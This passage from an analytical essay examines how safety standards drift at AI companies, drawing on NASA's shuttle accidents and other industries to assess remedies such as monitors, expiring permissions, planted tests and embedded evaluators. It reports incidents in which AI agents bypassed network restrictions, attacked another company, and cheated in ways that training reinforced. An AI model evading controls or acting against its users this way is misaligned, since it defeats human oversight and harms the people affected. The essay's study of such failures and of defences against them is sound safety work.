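The June 27 alert stands out in hindsight because agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. To judge whether the on-call staff were careless, one would need to know how many similar alerts they handled that month, which OpenAI's account doesn't say. If they let 200 evaluations continue and only one turned out badly, their judgment may have been reasonable. Responders at a large AI company can't stop work every time something looks odd, given how many transcripts automated systems flag at Anthropic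 alone.

The observation in late May is easier to judge without hindsight. Agents had reached the internet even though OpenAI had disabled their access, and anyone who knew nothing about Hugging Face could still see that this broke a rule.

Drift theories have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they start from disasters. Barkett and colleagues say they chose their three cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 companies have a disaster, and investigators find drift in nine of them. If 900 of the other 990 companies had also drifted, the risk of disaster would be about 1% with or without drift. If only 99 of the 990 had drifted, the risk would be about 8% for companies that drifted and 0.1% for the others. Investigators who studied only the ten disasters would find the same thing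 in both situations.

Sedlar, Irwin, Martin and Roberts published a systematic review of normalization of deviance in high-risk industries in 2023. According to Barkett and colleagues, it covered 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and found consistent evidence of the process in every industry. That is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to NASA. But the review collected research that had applied the idea of normalization, so it can't show how common the process is in organizations that nobody has studied. Finding drift in every industry could also make it less useful as a warning, because if drift is nearly universal and disasters are rare, most drift ends without a disaster, or has so far.

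Barkett and colleagues hope to fill part of the gap with testimony from people who have left AI companies. They name Kokotajlo, Leike and William Saunders, and Robinson's essay now adds to this testimony. If such people independently described the same erosion of standards and dated it to the same times as policy revisions, the case for normalization would be stronger. But all four worked at OpenAI, so their agreement would be weak evidence about Anthropic or Google. Earlier accounts may also have influenced later ones.

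The most useful evidence would be records from companies where nothing has gone wrong, showing what warnings staff received, what they decided and why. Barkett and colleagues observe that intact organizations withhold this kind of documentation. OpenAI published its chronology of May and June only after its agents had attacked another company.

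## What could stop or reverse the drift?

Most proposals for stopping drift would add a new rule, office or review. People who drifted from the old rules can drift from new ones too, so a remedy has to keep working after the scare that prompted it has faded. NASA is a good test case because it reorganized its safety work after the Challenger accident and lost a second shuttle 17 years later.

### Columbia and the reforms after Challenger

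On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had damaged the left wing during launch, which let hot gas in. The original specification did not allow the tank to shed any foam. But debris hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. Photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images, and managers came to treat repairing the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and managers postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

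The presidential commission on Challenger recommended a safety office with authority across NASA, independent of the programs it checked. NASA opened the office in July 1986, but safety staff still relied on funding from the programs and space centers they oversaw. In 1990 congressional auditors found that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organization. In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a contractor, along with many safety responsibilities, and cut tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. By 2003 the shuttle program manager had only one person on safety staff.

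The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had undone the reforms over time, and described how this usually happens. After a public failure, an organization puts safety first and diverts money and energy to it from other goals. As memories of the crisis fade, outside pressure pushes the organization back toward its old priorities. At NASA, much of that pressure came from repeated government budget cuts. The agency cut its safety staff, assuming contractors would take over the work, and 87 missions without a major accident made the cuts look harmless.

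The reforms also made staff overconfident, because they believed that a system with so many changes must be safe. After Challenger, NASA had begun to separate "in-family" problems, which engineers had seen before and believed they understood, from "out-of-family" ones, so that new problems would get more attention. NASA came to treat foam strikes as in-family, which made them easier to discount.

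NASA's safety staff were more visible before the Columbia accident than before Challenger, but they had no more influence. The night before the Challenger launch, nobody thought to invite them to the conference call in which engineers argued against flying. While Columbia was in orbit, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike, but they only listened and agreed. Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing had to show a "mandatory need" for them, which they couldn't do without the photographs.

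Vaughan largely wrote the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, so the Board's account doesn't independently confirm her theory. But the diagnosis wasn't only hindsight, because an outside review team had warned in 1999, before Columbia's loss, that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk.

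Graham Warwick reports that the Board had "no confidence" that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The Board recommended an independent engineering authority. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, and it grounded the fleet for about a year when the first of them shed a large piece of foam. This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the risk had fallen, because at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about two in three. The shuttle retired in 2011, too soon to show whether the new caution would have lasted.

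### Fresh evidence for each model

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies require new evidence of safety for each generation of AI models, treating earlier releases as precedent but not as proof that the new models are safe. This would interrupt drift at the point where staff judge a risk by the last one they accepted. Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on an earlier model's record. Boeing modified the old 737 partly so that regulators could certify the new plane as a variant, which spared airlines expensive simulator training. It was certified as a variant although its engines and software were different.

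The main drawback is how long it takes to collect the evidence. A company with 30,000 agents, each doing one run a day, could collect enough runs without a failure to support a claim that at most one run in 1,000 fails within a few hours. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take 100 days, and by then the company might have replaced the model.

A company therefore can't justify every permission afresh for every model. It can start a new model with narrow permissions, quickly widen those where mistakes would do little harm, and keep production databases and credentials out of reach throughout. Barkett and colleagues want each such stage to require evidence that the system is safe. If a rollout continues until somebody proves it is dangerous, the people urging caution carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. The policy would annoy staff most in the first days after a release,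 when they are most eager to use the new model.

### Permissions that expire

An engineer's allow-rules can outlast her reasons for writing them, because they now stay in place until she removes them. If each rule expired after a month, or whenever the model changed, she would have to renew the ones she still wanted. Old exceptions would no longer pile up unnoticed, and each renewal would leave a dated record of who wanted the permission and why.

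Expiry has proved practical in web security. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates proving a website's identity, introduced certificates that last 90 days, so a thief can't use a stolen key for long. But most sites renew them automatically, so nobody reconsiders whether the site should have the certificate.

People can renew permissions thoughtlessly. Before the Challenger accident, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, but a manager waived it for six flights in a row. Requiring a decision before each flight didn't help because the decision had become as routine as approving a permission prompt.

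A renewal interrupts drift only if it requires a new review. Someone other than the engineer should approve it after seeing both the original limit and the current one. A security reviewer might then notice that an agent's access had grown from one folder in March to the whole company network by September through small monthly changes. Because this takes two people's time, a company might require it only for rules that allow access outside the sandbox and let software renew the rest.

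### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program, but pilots hesitated to confess errors to an agency that could punish them. Since 1976 NASA has run the program as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names from the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't penalize pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly.

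Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault system modeled on this one for AI. It would counter structural secrecy by passing warnings between teams, such as the late-May sighting of the message board at OpenAI. Reports would also record near misses, so readers would be less likely to treat a lucky escape as a success. For example, an engineer could admit that she had switched off the prompts overnight and found in the morning that her agent had tried to change a production database. Automated monitors might record the attempt, but only she could explain why she had switched the prompts off.

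Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, so a company would still need another way to measure failure rates. Pilots also have a stronger motive to report than engineers do, because their own lives are at risk.

Staff must also trust the promise of no blame. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Staff who believe his account are less likely to report near misses, whether or not it is right.

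Serious incidents also need to be investigated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the serious ones. In May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators would run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, search the training data for similar behavior that training might have rewarded, and judge whether the company's planned fix addressed the cause.

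METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings in full.

### Treating small failures as important

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) they describe a "preoccupation with failure", in which staff treat a small lapse as a possible sign of trouble in the whole system. In one example, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The commander diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the seaman received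 a formal commendation the next day.

An AI company could investigate why an agent tried a forbidden command, even if a classifier blocked it. This would interrupt drift early, before people get used to the anomaly. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 20,000 actions in August, so staff could not investigate each one in depth, but they could group similar ones and study each new kind.

Weick and Sutcliffe started from successful organizations, so their evidence for this remedy could not show how many others had the same habits and still failed. The evidence for drift has the opposite weakness, since it starts from failures. Commanders can reward a seaman for stopping flights, but they can't make him worry about a lost tool. NASA's managers sincerely believed that they had a strong safety culture.

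Barkett and colleagues suggest holding a pre-mortem before a release, in which staff imagine that it has ended in disaster and work out a plausible chain of decisions that led there. Staff can do the same for a proposed change in permissions in an afternoon, and the exercise lets a doubter describe a danger without accusing anyone. But it can become a formality if nobody has to change the plan afterwards.

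### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun or bomb into the scan of a real bag, a method called threat image projection. If the screener misses it, a message on the screen reveals the test. The method addresses the stage of drift when people stop looking because they never find anything.

For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools, but when only one in 100 did, they missed 30%. Planted threats raise the number that a screener sees, although the number of real threats stays the same.

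An AI company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the work people review. Suppose that one agent change in 10,000 is harmful and a reviewer reads 50 a day. She would see a harmful one about once every nine months. If one in every 100 changes were a planted imitation, she would see one every other day, and the company would learn what share she caught. The company should test its classifiers in the same way, because they now make most of the decisions.

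Reviewers may learn to recognize the fakes, and the company has to make sure that no planted flaw reaches a product. Planted tests also don't guarantee security. In 2015, after American airports had used projected threats for years, undercover investigators got mock explosives and weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators also tested body searches, so baggage screeners were not responsible for every failure.

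### Authority to stop the work

Columbia's safety representatives lacked the means to disagree because they depended on the shuttle program for money and analysis. A year before the accident, a task force had proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to each launch, which it could refuse to turn.

The Board found a lasting example in the US Navy. Its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, began two months after the Thresher sank in 1963 and was still running 40 years later. A program manager can't relax a requirement without approval from the separate organizations that set technical standards and check compliance. In the Navy's nuclear reactor program, the director serves for at least eight years and staff record the reason for every technical requirement. When nobody objects to a proposal, managers must examine it critically themselves. The reactor program had also trained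 more than 5,000 people in the lessons of Challenger since 1996, while NASA had no comparable training about its own accidents.

The Aerospace Corporation independently verifies launches for the US Air Force. Launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The Board credited the corporation with greatly reducing engineering errors, but the rockets and customers also differed, so verification may not explain the whole gap. The Board chose the Navy programs and the corporation because they were successful, but these cases still suggest that a safety check lasts longer when its staff don't rely on money or approval from the people they check.

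Barkett and colleagues would apply this to AI by letting a safety team delay or stop a release. The managers responsible for shipping could not overrule the team. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing, and staff could escalate those objections outside that chain of command.

OpenAI has adopted part of this in the rules it wrote after the Hugging Face incident. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, on-call staff had decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The new rule reverses NASA's burden of proof, because responders are expected to assume there is danger until they have shown otherwise.

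OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether these responders are independent of the people who want the run to continue. The rule also depends on which alerts count as most severe. If false alarms stopped training twice a week, staff would have good reason to narrow the category, and a real warning might then fall outside it. NASA's in-family category went wrong in the same way. Someone outside the training teams should therefore approve any change to the categories.

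### What the companies changed in 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI found that this training had reinforced some of the cheating that led to the attack. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, quarantined the model mainly responsible, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

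According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, on September 20 an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The new controls had not contained the agent, but the company acted and reported the failure within days. Earlier, about seven weeks had passed between when its staff first saw the message board and when the evaluations ended in July.

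OpenAI also now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For its stronger Astra-class models, the rule also covers everyday use with tools. That includes agents that staff run for their own work, so the rule is more directly relevant to drift than a training pause is.

Anthropic announced similar steps on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and reassigned engineers.

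Both companies meant the pauses to be short corrections that gave them time before resuming. OpenAI's monitoring requirement could be a lasting change of standard, because it depends on what a model can do and has no end date. Changing it would take a decision, which can leave a record. But the monitoring uses a lot of computing power, which makes it a likely target for cuts after a year without an incident.

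OpenAI has also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in the nuclear and offshore oil industries already have to write them. A good safety case requires people to judge an expansion of an agent's authority against the original hazard rather than against the last exception they allowed.

But a safety case can drift too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

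By late November, about four months after the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told Mills that they were accepting some delay for safety or security. NASA was also still reforming four months after Challenger, but auditors found its new safety office inadequate after four years, and its largest transfer of safety work to a contractor came after ten. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan credit the fierce public reaction to the incidents but leave open whether companies will change their behavior. They want lawmakers to clarify that companies are liable for what their agents do, which would keep up some pressure after public attention moves on.

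### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company might notice a slow change that a test before release would miss, because they can follow a model through training, talk to staff and report incidents. Amodei proposed in September that AI companies admit such evaluators, and Altman agreed to match the commitment. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as its partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture both expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

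Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and no payment that depends on their findings.

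Accenture seems a poor choice by the first condition, though it meets other needs. It has staff and money that small nonprofits lack, it understands how businesses use AI, and it may be large enough to afford losing one partner. But even if nobody asks it to soften a finding, its evaluators know that a harsh report could cost their colleagues business. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

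Using a nonprofit evaluator doesn't settle the question of independence either. According to AFP, former White House AI adviser David Sacks is among those who doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic, which is also working with another evaluator, SecureBio, wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

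The companies have also argued about what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, although both had publicly supported independent publication. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose that it made major redactions.

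The right to publish matters more here than in an ordinary audit because, under these arrangements, evaluators who find that staff have given agents too much authority can't stop it. They can only tell the company or the public. NASA's outside safety panel was in a similar position. It warned in 1985 that the agency was wrongly treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle, but the launches continued.

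### Whether outsiders would drift too

An evaluator who spends years eating lunch with a company's engineers and using the same agents may come to share their belief that their employer is more careful than other AI companies. Barkett and colleagues found that decades of mostly successful collaboration led Boeing's regulator to trust the company instead of checking its work. The Columbia board also worried that inspectors who worked inside NASA's processing divisions would grow too familiar with the programs they oversaw.

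Financial auditing offers the best evidence on tenure. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until its collapse in 2001. In 2000 it earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. In 2002 Congress restricted such consulting and required lead audit partners to rotate after five years. Yet Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) compared companies that had committed accounting fraud with others and found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years. They found no sign that long tenure made it more likely.

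New reviewers miss things because they don't yet know where to look. It would therefore be a mistake for AI companies to replace the whole reviewing organization often. Their systems change every few months, and METR's past reviews help it judge the next one. Rotating individual reviewers within the same organization would preserve most of that knowledge and regularly bring in people who hadn't watched the standard change.

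Using several evaluators would also help, provided they publish their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum's signers want. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who sees only one company can compare it only with its own past.

Evaluators also need to examine the permissions that staff grant their own agents. Anthropic's description of Accenture's work mentions testing models and safeguards, but not these permissions. To notice drift, an evaluator would need a dated record of each change and the reason for it. She would also need to compare the current rules with the oldest ones in the record, not with those in place when she arrived.
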